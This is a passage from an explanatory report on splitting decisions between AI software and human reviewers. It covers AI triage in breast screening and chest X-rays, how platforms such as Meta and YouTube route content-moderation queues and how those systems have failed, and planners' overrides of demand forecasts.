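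| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group had more recalls than the comparison group before correction and slightly fewer after it. The correction is reasonable and passed several checks, including one in which a pretend intervention produced almost no effect. But the finding that AI left recalls unchanged depends entirely on this correction, which cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. The increase in detection is better supported because it appears in both the corrected and uncorrected results and in the Swedish trial.

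#### The two functions' records

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each exam and might have caught some.

The normal tag was wrong for at least 20 women in the AI group, or one in about 7,700 tagged exams. Radiologists found these cancers anyway, but recalled 1,905 women with normal tags to do so. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that, compared with standard reading, leaving all exams with normal tags unread would have cut recalls by 15% and found 16.7% more cancers, instead of the 17.6% more actually found.

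That calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and the tag may have caused some of those misses. Radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged exams in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, to how radiologists chose their exams, or to the "normal" label making them look less carefully. Data on interval cancers would help distinguish these explanations, but those cancers take two or three years to appear, and the published results don't include them.

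### Risk in one country, confidence in the other

Sweden's rule is risk-based routing. Germany's software uses the same kind of score but shows a result only at the two ends of the scale, where the AI is confident that an exam is normal or suspicious. This is a confidence rule, though in this study it guided radiologists' attention instead of replacing their readings.

Neither study tested a novelty score. A clean-looking mammogram from an unfamiliar machine, like the invented example with a predicted risk of 2%, would probably get a single reader in Sweden and a "normal" tag in Germany. The Swedish trial could not have shown much about such images, because all its mammograms came from one make of machine. The German sites used machines from five manufacturers, but the overall result doesn't show whether any of them was unfamiliar to the AI.

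A Scottish study used another signal, disagreement between the AI and people. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI program alongside ordinary double reading for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. When the AI recommended recalling a woman and the radiologists didn't, people reviewed the images again. This happened for 1,345 women, 11 of whom turned out to have cancer.

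That is one cancer per 122 extra reviews, a much lower yield than the German alerts had. The Scottish threshold was far less strict. It sent back 12% of exams, while the German alert appeared for under 1%. The Scottish reviews found about 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 from the German alerts. Of the extra reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less.

Comparing results across such studies has limits. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, pooled the Swedish trial with two others but advised readers not to use the pooled result, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. In one of the other trials, for example, AI replaced one of two radiologists for every woman, with no routing by risk.

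### Images that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports the Spanish trial that Allegretto described, which tested full automation of low-risk exams in live screening. All 31,301 women were screened under two systems. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI declared low-risk exams normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

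The AI system cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable increase. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays, the workload fell just as much, but detection and recalls stayed about the same. The AI's dismissals can therefore save work without lowering overall detection, but the effect on the remaining exams depends on the type of image.

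#### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays suit this kind of automation because so many are normal. A program scores each film, files those it classifies as normal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such programs and estimated their pooled sensitivity at 97.8%, so the programs wrongly filed about 2% of abnormal films as normal.

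The review gives counts for each study, from which the percentages in the third column follow.

| Country and people | Films filed as normal | Abnormal films among them | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 315,491 | 290 (0.09%) | 99.9% |
| India, general population | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (0.10%) | 66.7% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 936,252 | 749 (0.08%) | 96.2% |
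| Singapore, hospital patients | 5,989 | 299 (5.0%) | 97.6% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 99.1% |

Sensitivity is a poor guide to how safe it is to leave unread the films a program files as normal. The Danish program had a sensitivity of 99.1%, yet one in 13 of the films it filed as normal was abnormal, because most patients in that sample had abnormal films. The Indian program missed a third of all abnormal films, but these made up only one in a thousand of the films it filed as normal. Not every abnormal finding is serious. Before it stopped reading these films, a hospital would want to know both the program's sensitivity and the share of films filed as normal that are abnormal.

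The Russian result looks the strongest but needs the most caution. It comes from the only large study under real working conditions, which Vasilev's own team ran. Its counts imply that 45% of the films were abnormal and that the program raised no false alarms, but according to the review, 1% to 20% of chest films are usually abnormal. The study probably counted every film that the program passed to a radiologist as abnormal. The 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5% if 10% of all the films were actually abnormal, and 95% if 1% were.

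The programs also leave different shares of the work to radiologists, who would still read 45% of the Russian films but only 0.2% of the Indian ones. The review's counts do not separate films that a program found suspicious from films that it could not process, so readers cannot use them to calculate an error rate for a rule that sends unusual images to people. The review also left out one study's tests on tuberculosis and COVID-19, two diseases absent from the program's training data, because each test set contained only one disease.

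Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use and blame laws and regulations for the slow uptake. The low error rates lend some support to using them for healthy people having routine checks, but among hospital patients, 5% or more of the unread films might be abnormal. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

Professional and official bodies are more cautious about breast screening. In *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) present the European Society of Breast Imaging's position that AI is an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule. They wrote before the Swedish interval-cancer results appeared and cited the lack of long-term evidence as one reason. In Germany, the impartial members of the body that decides what public health insurance covers expect the environment ministry, which handles radiation protection,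 to examine adding AI to double reading. They expect a full scientific assessment if a preliminary review is favourable (G-BA, 2025).

### Exclusion lists, the novelty rule already in use

The British trial EDITH sends images with implants or non-standard views straight to people. In other studies too, radiologists read an image without AI if it is outside the software's intended use or the software fails to process it.

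The three breast-screening studies with live AI handled such images quite differently.

| Study | Exams with no AI result | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 368 of 53,043 (0.7%) | Two readers, without AI |
| Germany | None reported | The AI gave a prediction for every woman |
| Scotland | 1,260 (10.4%) outside the software's criteria | Ordinary double reading, and left out of the results |

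The Swedish trial excluded no group of women. Its software could analyse the special views that radiographers take of women with implants, and software failures accounted for nearly all of the 368 exams without a score. Women with implants are therefore "novel" under EDITH's rule but not under the Swedish one. An exclusion list reflects what a particular product can handle, and may be a poor measure of how unusual an image is in general.

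Lists can also make a system look better than it is. De Vries and colleagues simulated a combined system that would cut human readings by up to 31%, but they warn that this applies only to women whose images the AI accepts. If everyone else still needs ordinary double reading, the saving across all the women is about 28%. Many studies don't give enough information to make this adjustment. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography*, a review covering 447,676 exams, only one of seven studies reported technical failures.

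Sending these exams to people is sensible because the AI has no usable answer for them, but it is not evidence that people do especially well on unusual images. None of the three studies measured reviewers' advantage on these exams, and the numbers would often be too small to do so. Radiologists found no cancers among the first 306 Swedish women without a score. The group's average rate would predict about two, so the difference could easily be chance. A programme could learn more by running the AI silently on excluded exams wherever it can produce a score, then comparing its answers with the radiologists' once the outcomes are known.

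An exclusion list also can't catch a change that affects every image a little. The Scottish AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in older data from the same centre. De Vries and colleagues suspect either natural variation or an update to the mammography machines' software, which a check for supported equipment would not have caught. The vendor had advised recalibrating the AI before the study, but the team lacked the time and the approvals, so it kept the old thresholds and paused further changes to the machines.

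The sign of trouble was the share of exams the AI flagged, which a programme can track from the first week without waiting for diagnoses. Schiaffino and colleagues call for continuing checks on recalls, biopsies and cancers found. Those figures also depend on what radiologists do, so they may stay steady for a while if people are correcting the AI's mistakes.

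## Content moderation: platform records and studies of review queues

Social media companies route far more decisions than any screening programme. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's own figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is four million posts per reviewer each month, so software has to decide almost all of them alone. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day when the Oversight Board, which rules on its disputed moderation decisions, examined one of Meta's programmes. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day.

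### One post, from score to appeal

Classifiers give a post a score between 0 and 1 for each rule it might break. Lykouris and Weng describe applying two fixed thresholds to such scores as typical practice. For example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, leave up those below 0.30, and send the rest to human review. A photo of a street fight with a slang caption would go to review if it scored 0.60 for inciting violence. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar system, which may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain and ranks less certain cases for reviewers.

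A report from another user can also lead to a review, although Meta's software settles some reports without a person. The software matches posts that need human review with reviewers who know the language and the subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. If the platform removes a post, its author can usually appeal for a second decision.

The two thresholds work as a confidence rule because people review only the posts that score between them. Many posts may still be waiting, so the platform needs another rule for the order in which people see them.

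### How Meta orders the queue

Meta ranks posts on three factors: severity (how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. Meta gives no formula, but the simplest one would multiply the three factors. The example below applies that formula to three invented posts.

| Post | Harm per 1,000 views | Expected views | Chance it breaks a rule | Expected harm if left up |
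|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in new slang | 2 | 5,000 | 50% | 5 |
| Possible suicide threat | 50 | 2,000 | 40% | 40 |
| Fast-spreading health rumour | 2 | 500,000 | 30% | 300 |

A confidence rule would put the insult first, and so would a novelty rule if the slang is new to the model. Ranking by the product of likelihood, severity and audience puts it last. In a queue of scores between 0.30 and 0.95, the likelihoods differ by a factor of about three at most, while severity and audience can differ by factors of hundreds. Severity and audience will therefore usually determine the order, which makes Meta's queue largely a stakes rule.

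Unlike the formula for reviewer advantage, this ranking does not account for reviewers' own errors. It also leaves out the harm of removing a legitimate post. Meta's cross-check programme, which the Oversight Board examined, partly addresses that harm by giving posts from selected prominent users extra review before removal.

Stakes also influence which posts get no human review. Facebook product manager Ryan Barnes told reporters that the company expected to automate more decisions on violations that were less severe and not spreading fast, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes a January 2025 announcement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company would focus its filters on illegal and high-severity violations and wait for a user's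 report before acting on lesser ones. Meta would also require much higher confidence before taking a post down.

Novelty is not one of the three ranking factors, but Meta says that its reviewers now focus more on "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex content", and that people tend to make better decisions than technology about such content. Novelty routing rests on the same premise, but Meta gives no figures to support it. Under the ranking, a novel post reaches a person only if it gets a middling score or if somebody reports it.

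### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast one of the attacks on Facebook Live. According to the company's timeline in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast lasted about 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. No one reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police called, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

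Facebook's software did not flag the video. Rosen attributes this to a shortage of training data, since such systems need many thousands of examples and these events are rare. Nobody reported the video during the broadcast, when a report would have received accelerated review. Facebook also accelerated reports about recently ended broadcasts, but only if the user gave suicide as the reason, and the person who reported this video after it ended had chosen a different reason.

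According to a leaked internal review described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, the video scored relatively low on the classifier for graphic violence. The stakes were extremely high, but a ranking based on the model's scores can't put a post at the front of the queue if the model scores it as harmless. Any moderator would have understood the video within seconds, so human review had a very large advantage over the model. This is the clearest real case for a rule that sends unfamiliar content to reviewers.

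It is harder to say whether a novelty score would have found the video in time. Rosen worried that software sensitive enough to catch such footage would also flag thousands of video game streams, and that reviewers might then miss the real attack. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If a score flagged 1% of one million, reviewers would receive about seven videos a minute and would have to watch each one immediately. The software might also have classed the footage as familiar because it resembled first-person games, just as the network trained to recognise cats classed dogs as familiar.

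Facebook's main technical remedy was to make this kind of video less novel to its model. According to Gizmodo, it collected police and body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational shooting and simulations. Training on these cut the time needed to flag a livestreamed shooting from five minutes to about 12 seconds. The software still missed at least two later livestreamed shootings. Facebook also improved user reporting, which doesn't depend on the model, by letting people report violence or terrorism with a single click.

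Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 80% of them at upload. Software can recognise an exact copy once people have identified the original, but users kept re-editing the video or filming it from their screens, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It used the soundtrack to identify some versions that the software could not match visually. A single human decision can settle a huge number of later cases here, although determined users can keep altering the material so that software no longer recognises it.

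### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020, the pandemic removed much of the industry's review capacity within weeks. The table compares the first quarter of the year with the second, which was the first full quarter after that loss.

| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: suicide and self-injury posts acted on | 1.7 million | 0.91 million |
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury posts acted on | 1.3 million | 0.28 million |
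| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation posts acted on | about 1 million | 0.48 million |
| Facebook: hate speech posts acted on | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The Facebook and Instagram figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, blamed the declines on the shortage of reviewers, because Facebook relied heavily on people to review suicide and child-exploitation content. Hate speech removals rose because Facebook had improved its detection software and extended it in several languages, so they might have risen even with a full staff.

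The reviewer shortage can't explain the whole decline in the number of suicide and self-injury posts acted on. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the fall came before April, although reviewers went home only in March. Instagram's figure was back at 1.3 million by the third quarter of 2020, while reviewer capacity was still reduced. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that the company was by then reserving its reviewers for the most sensitive content, including suicide and child nudity. These counts don't measure how much harmful material stayed up.

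The figures also don't show how many removals were mistakes. Facebook often could not offer appeals in the second quarter, so there was almost no appeals data, the usual sign of wrongful removals. Gizmodo noticed that Facebook still restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism. That number equals 6% of the 8.7 million such posts it acted on in the quarter, though it may have removed some of the restored posts before the quarter began.

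#### Over-enforcement by choice

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between two ways of working with fewer reviewers. The company could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some wouldn't break its rules. It chose the second option and accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. So YouTube used the stakes to decide how readily software removed a video, as well as which videos people reviewed.

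Total removals rose by 87%, based on the figures in Tubefilter (2020), although YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled.

YouTube also moved some human review from before removal to after it. It assigned extra staff to appeals and, unless it was very confident of a violation, did not issue strikes (penalties that count against an account) for videos that software had removed without human review. In effect, uploaders chose which removals a person would check by appealing. Uploaders know things that the software doesn't, such as what they meant by a video, but they also have an interest in the outcome.

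TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos that quarter. That is 1.4% of all removals, up from about 0.7% in the quarter before. The 1.4% is a minimum for wrongful removals, since fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. If unappealed removals had been wrong as often as appealed ones, half of all removals would have been mistakes. The true rate was probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the published figures don't allow a close estimate.

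### Which comments should fill a fixed queue?

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two routing rules on comments whose correct labels they already had. They trained models on discussion comments from Wikipedia, about 9.6% of which were toxic, and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, where 2.5% were toxic. One rule sent moderators the comments with the highest predicted probability of toxicity, p. The other sent those with the highest uncertainty, p × (1 − p), which peaks when p is 50%. They varied the share of all comments that moderators could review from 0.1% to 20%.

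They define review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. Since they assume the moderator is always right,

accuracy of the whole system = accuracy of the model + share reviewed × review efficiency

The study's simplest model was right about 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If moderators reviewed 5% of comments and the model was wrong on 40% of those, correcting the errors would raise accuracy to 94.3%. If the model was wrong on only 10% of the reviewed comments, accuracy would rise to 92.8%.

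Ranking comments by the model's uncertainty worked better than ranking them by predicted toxicity. Kivlichan and colleagues report that it improved review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, the choice of ranking rule mattered more than the choice of model at every review capacity they tried. Ranking by toxicity is a risk rule, so reviewers start with the comments the model is sure are toxic and mostly confirm correct answers.

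At high review capacities, the toxicity rule became more efficient than the uncertainty rule at finding errors. The models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones. Once moderators have time to check everything the model flags, they correct all its false alarms, including confident ones that an uncertainty rule would not send to them. This happened at a much lower capacity on the news comments, probably because toxic comments were rarer there and moderators needed less capacity to check all the flagged ones. Even when the toxicity rule was more efficient, the uncertainty rule kept a higher combined AUROC, which measures how well the whole system separates toxic comments from harmless ones.

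The news comments also show that accuracy alone can mislead a platform when a model is used in a new setting. The simplest model's AUROC for toxicity fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites, but its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Labeling every news comment harmless would have been about 97.5% accurate.

Kivlichan and colleagues did not test a pure novelty rule, but they identified a likely source of confident errors. Models learn to associate certain words with abuse and then misjudge people who reclaim a slur or quote one to condemn it. An uncertainty rule won't send these confident errors to a moderator. The moderators were simulated, so the study did not measure how well people judge the comments each rule selects.

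### Backlogs, and what a review teaches the model

A fixed queue size does not account for the continuous arrival of posts or the harm they do while they wait. Lykouris and Weng's model includes both. The software can identify only a post's type, such as posts that contain a certain word. A reviewer finds out whether the particular post is harmful. The system decides whether to keep or remove each post for now, whether to put it in the queue, and which waiting post a free reviewer sees next.

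When the system already knows how often each type is harmful, their rule sends a post to the queue if

weight × expected harm per hour of the best automatic decision × hours that people will view the post ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

Suppose the best automatic decision does an expected 0.4 units of harm per hour, people will view the post for 50 hours, and the weight is 0.5. The left side is 10, so the post joins the queue only if no more than 10 similar ones are waiting. The threshold for review therefore rises when reviewers fall behind and drops when they catch up. In simulations where capacity regularly fell from nine reviewers to two, this rule came close to the best achievable result. Rules that ignored the backlog, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers on duty, did much worse, and their losses grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in view.

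#### A new type that nobody reviews

The more important result for novelty concerns types of post whose harmfulness the system has to learn. It learns only from posts that people review, and their labels arrive late if the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng simulated two types of post. Half the posts of the first type were harmful, and posts of this type stayed in view for a long time. Posts of the second type stayed in view for less time, but 95% of them were harmful, and none appeared until 5,000 periods into the simulation.

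One learning rule used an optimistic estimate of how much reviewing each type of post would help. It still never sent a post of the second type to review, because the first type always had the longer queue. The rule therefore had no evidence that the new type was harmful and kept leaving it up. Based on the simulation's arrival rates, about 38,000 posts of this type appeared, of which roughly 36,000 were harmful.

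The proposed remedy is to reserve one priority place in the queue for a post of a type that the system can't yet classify as acceptable or harmful. Once someone reviews that post, the place opens for another. With this change, the system identified the second type as harmful early on.

This gives a reason for novelty routing that doesn't depend on the post under review. Suppose a new insult will appear in 10,000 posts and is harmful in 95% of them, but the software leaves them all up. If 20 reviews are enough to change the default to removal, they prevent about 9,000 errors, or 450 per review, whereas correcting posts one at a time prevents at most one error per review. The benefit is greatest at the beginning and almost gone once the software has learned the pattern.

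The calculation assumes that the first 20 reviews are right. Lykouris and Weng make the same assumption and list imperfect reviewers as an open problem. If moderators misunderstand a new expression in the same way, the software will repeat their mistake thousands of times. The model also assumes that the harmfulness of each type stays the same, which isn't true of slang that changes meaning.

### Novelty scores for toxic text

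To use novelty in a queue, a platform has to detect it. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this with a language model they had trained to recognise toxic news comments. They set a threshold on softmax confidence that accepted 95% of familiar comments. The same threshold also accepted as familiar all of the maths problems and computer code they tried, 92% of sentences from film reviews, and 93% of texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written and often subtly toxic statements about minority groups. Three established novelty scores did somewhat better but still accepted most of the texts in all four sets.

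Abbas and colleagues then had a larger language model write examples of unfamiliar text, and trained the classifier to put such text in a separate class. The classifier now accepted none of the maths or code, 10% of the film reviews and 13% of the ToxiGen texts. The generated examples imitated the kind of text in each test, and slang that doesn't exist yet is difficult to imitate. In a further test, though, a detector trained on imitations of ToxiGen and maths problems also recognised code.

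They also tested the scores as routing rules on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar text. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Trained novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | ToxiGen statements | 17.0% | 11.9% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| Chatbot exchanges about unethical behaviour | Exchanges about sex, drugs and weapons | 16.7% | 17.3% |
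| Chatbot exchanges about unethical behaviour | Exchanges with discrimination and hate speech | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The novelty score won clearly in the first two tests and lost narrowly in the others. In the third, removing a fifth of the texts by novelty took out 44% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 27% when removing by confidence, but removing by confidence left fewer errors. Abbas and colleagues say that the confidence score mistakenly removed familiar texts with uncertain predictions. A router should send such texts to human review, as the image benchmarks also showed.

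### When nobody has decided the right answer

A platform decides what its own rules forbid, so the right answer for a new symbol, phrase or event may not exist until somebody writes a policy. In breast screening, by contrast, a biopsy or a later diagnosis eventually shows who was right. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook banned all copies of the video, including excerpts in news reports and copies people shared to raise awareness. A moderator's decision about a news excerpt before the ban could not have been right or wrong under that rule.

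A later policy change can also affect whether a moderator's decision counts as correct. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company clarified its nudity policy in late 2020 and then restored some images it had removed. A moderator who removed one in September could have followed the rules and still be recorded in later data as having made an error. For such posts, the reviewer's error rate in the formula depends on which version of the policy is applied.

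An organisation can instead measure whether moderators agree, though high agreement may mean little. Two moderators who each removed a random 10% of posts would agree on 82% of all posts, mostly because both left a post up. Moderators can also agree and be wrong. In one case, the Oversight Board learned that two reviewers had both removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting. Meta could not explain why, partly because moderators do not have to record their reasons.

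In the same case, Meta told the board that it prefers reviewers not to infer what a user meant, because decisions are more consistent when they don't, and that it removes content when the intent is unclear. The main reason to send an unusual post to a person is that people are supposed to understand context better than software does. Reviewers who aren't allowed to use that understanding lose this advantage and apply much the same rule as the software.

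There is little evidence on how often people agree about moderation decisions. Gizmodo describes an experiment in which Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules on hate speech. Moderators removed about half. This shows a large disagreement between outsiders and moderators over an established rule, but it doesn't show which side applied the rule correctly. A limited search found no figure for how often moderators agree on slang, symbols or events that are too new for the rules to cover.

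A platform could send the first examples of something new to the people who write policy, and use ordinary moderators once a rule exists. Rosen explained in November 2020 that Facebook already has specialised teams for policies that need more information than a reviewer can see in a post. A few decisions by such a team would also give the software more consistent labels to learn from than thousands of separate guesses by moderators.

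### Complaints and error rates under EU law

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform may not decide them by automated means alone. Users can therefore bring a decision under human oversight regardless of the model's confidence.

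Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, as well as indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down these indicators by official EU language.

A platform would learn little about novel content from an overall error rate. Suppose software decides a million posts and gets 2% wrong. If 1,000 of those posts contain a new hate symbol and the software misjudges 60% of them, the overall rate rises only to 2.06%. Reversals, like YouTube's appeals, miss the mistakes that nobody contested. To learn how well the software handles new material, a platform would have to sample that material separately and wait for a policy on it before scoring the results.

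### Language models in the queue

Large language models have recently taken over much of the reviewers' work. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) quotes Meta's January 2025 plan to have them give a "second opinion" on some content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta also uses them to remove posts from the review queue when they classify the posts as non-violating with high confidence. This confidence rule is one-sided because a person sees a post only if the model classifies it as a violation or has low confidence in its classification.

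Clearing harmless posts in this way raises the share of violations among the posts reviewers see. If 200 of 1,000 waiting posts break the rules and the model correctly clears 500 harmless ones, that share rises from 20% to 40%. The experiments on unbalanced queues suggest this may change how people judge each post. A violation the model clears by mistake never reaches reviewers. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that Meta's safeguards have to keep up with fast-breaking crises.

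Language models replaced about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These figures come from The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Meta says that in its tests the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers had been wrong on 10% of posts, the models would have been wrong on 8.7%. These results are a good reason to let the models handle ordinary posts, but an average doesn't show whether models or people do better on unfamiliar ones.

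Stakes mostly determine which decisions are left to people. Meta reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for them, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* cites appeals over accounts and reports to law enforcement as examples.

Meta's position on novelty seems to have shifted. In November 2024 the company listed novel content among the things that people judge better. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes Meta's March 2026 announcement, which assigns to AI the areas "where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. The two statements are compatible if a new scam is usually a variation on an old one. Language models are trained on text about many scams, and they can apply a new written instruction immediately, whereas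 thousands of moderators have to learn it first. A platform could check this by having moderators and the model independently judge the same sample of posts from the first days of each new tactic, then scoring both once its policy team has decided the correct answers.

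## Company records of overridden demand forecasts

A company that sells goods has to decide how much of each product to make or order before it knows how much customers will buy. Supply-chain companies usually start with a forecasting support system, software that extrapolates each product's past sales into the next week or month. A demand planner can then override this forecast. Planners are supposed to do so only in exceptional circumstances that the sales history can't reflect, such as a coming promotion or a strike (the business equivalent of Meehl's broken leg).

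Planners usually choose for themselves which demand forecasts to review, whereas radiologists and moderators mostly receive their cases from a routing rule. The records are also unusually complete, because sales figures eventually come in for every product, including those whose forecasts nobody reviewed. A company can therefore compare the software's error with the error after an override.

### Measuring what an override adds

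Forecast value added is the improvement in accuracy from a person's change to a forecast. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a planner who raises a forecast from 600 units to 650. The company then sells 580. The table adds two invented months for the same product.

| Month | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Sales | Software's error | Planner's error |
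|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 |
| Promotion the planner knows about | 600 | 900 | 850 | 250 | 50 |
| Another small increase | 600 | 620 | 590 | 10 | 30 |

The average error is 93.3 units for the software and 50 for the planner. One version of the measure is

forecast value added = (1 − planner's average error ÷ software's average error) × 100%

which gives 46% here. Two of the three overrides did harm, but the planner still cut the average error by nearly half, because the one informed change was so large. Leaving the other two months alone would have raised the figure to 71%.

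*Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) combines results across products by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios. If a planner halves the error on one product and doubles it on another, the two changes cancel out and the value added is zero.

Doherty (2024), writing for the software company Lokad, objects that the measure ignores financial effects. Halving the error on paper clips counts as much as halving it on a cancer drug, so the measure leaves out the stakes. Companies can measure the financial effect of overrides directly. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment in which overrides raised profits.

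### Overrides at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the best-known study of company records, covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a British drug company, food company, maker of cleaning products and retailer. Overrides improved average accuracy at three of the four. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy, and planners did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it.

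Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts on average, but that figure describes the three manufacturers much better than the dataset as a whole. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), reports that planners changed about 70% of the manufacturers' forecasts but only about 10% of the retailer's. The overall share was 19% because the retailer supplied most of the data. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and could not have looked at them all.

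The working paper also gives errors before and after the overrides. The table shows them for the manufacturers, as percentages of actual sales.

| What the planner did | Forecasts | Median error, software | Median error, final | Mean error, software | Mean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it alone | 3,174 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Raised it | 4,013 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
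| Lowered it | 3,392 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |

Planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to change. The software's median error was about 20% on the forecasts they changed and under 14% on those they left alone. They also tended to adjust in the right direction. The forecasts they raised had typically been about 10% too low, and the ones they lowered about 14% too high.

They were worse at deciding how much to change the forecasts. After the override, raised forecasts were typically about 9% too high, while lowered ones were only about 2% too low. The typical raised forecast still became slightly more accurate, but some became so much worse that the mean error rose by more than ten points.

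Percentage errors exaggerate that harm. Forecasting 100 and selling 50 is a 100% error, but forecasting 50 and selling 100 is only a 50% error. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* proposes a measure that treats the two mistakes equally, and finds that overrides improved accuracy on average by that measure but reduced it by some traditional ones.

Across all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned increases, the improvement across those same forecasts would have been about nine points, more than twice what the planners achieved. Fildes and Goodwin calculate an improvement of over 20 points from such a ban, but their figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered.

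The retailer's increases roughly doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often choosing how much to stock rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. That is a reasonable way to set stock levels but a poor prediction of sales, and other managers could easily have mistaken one for the other.

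### What the size of a change indicates

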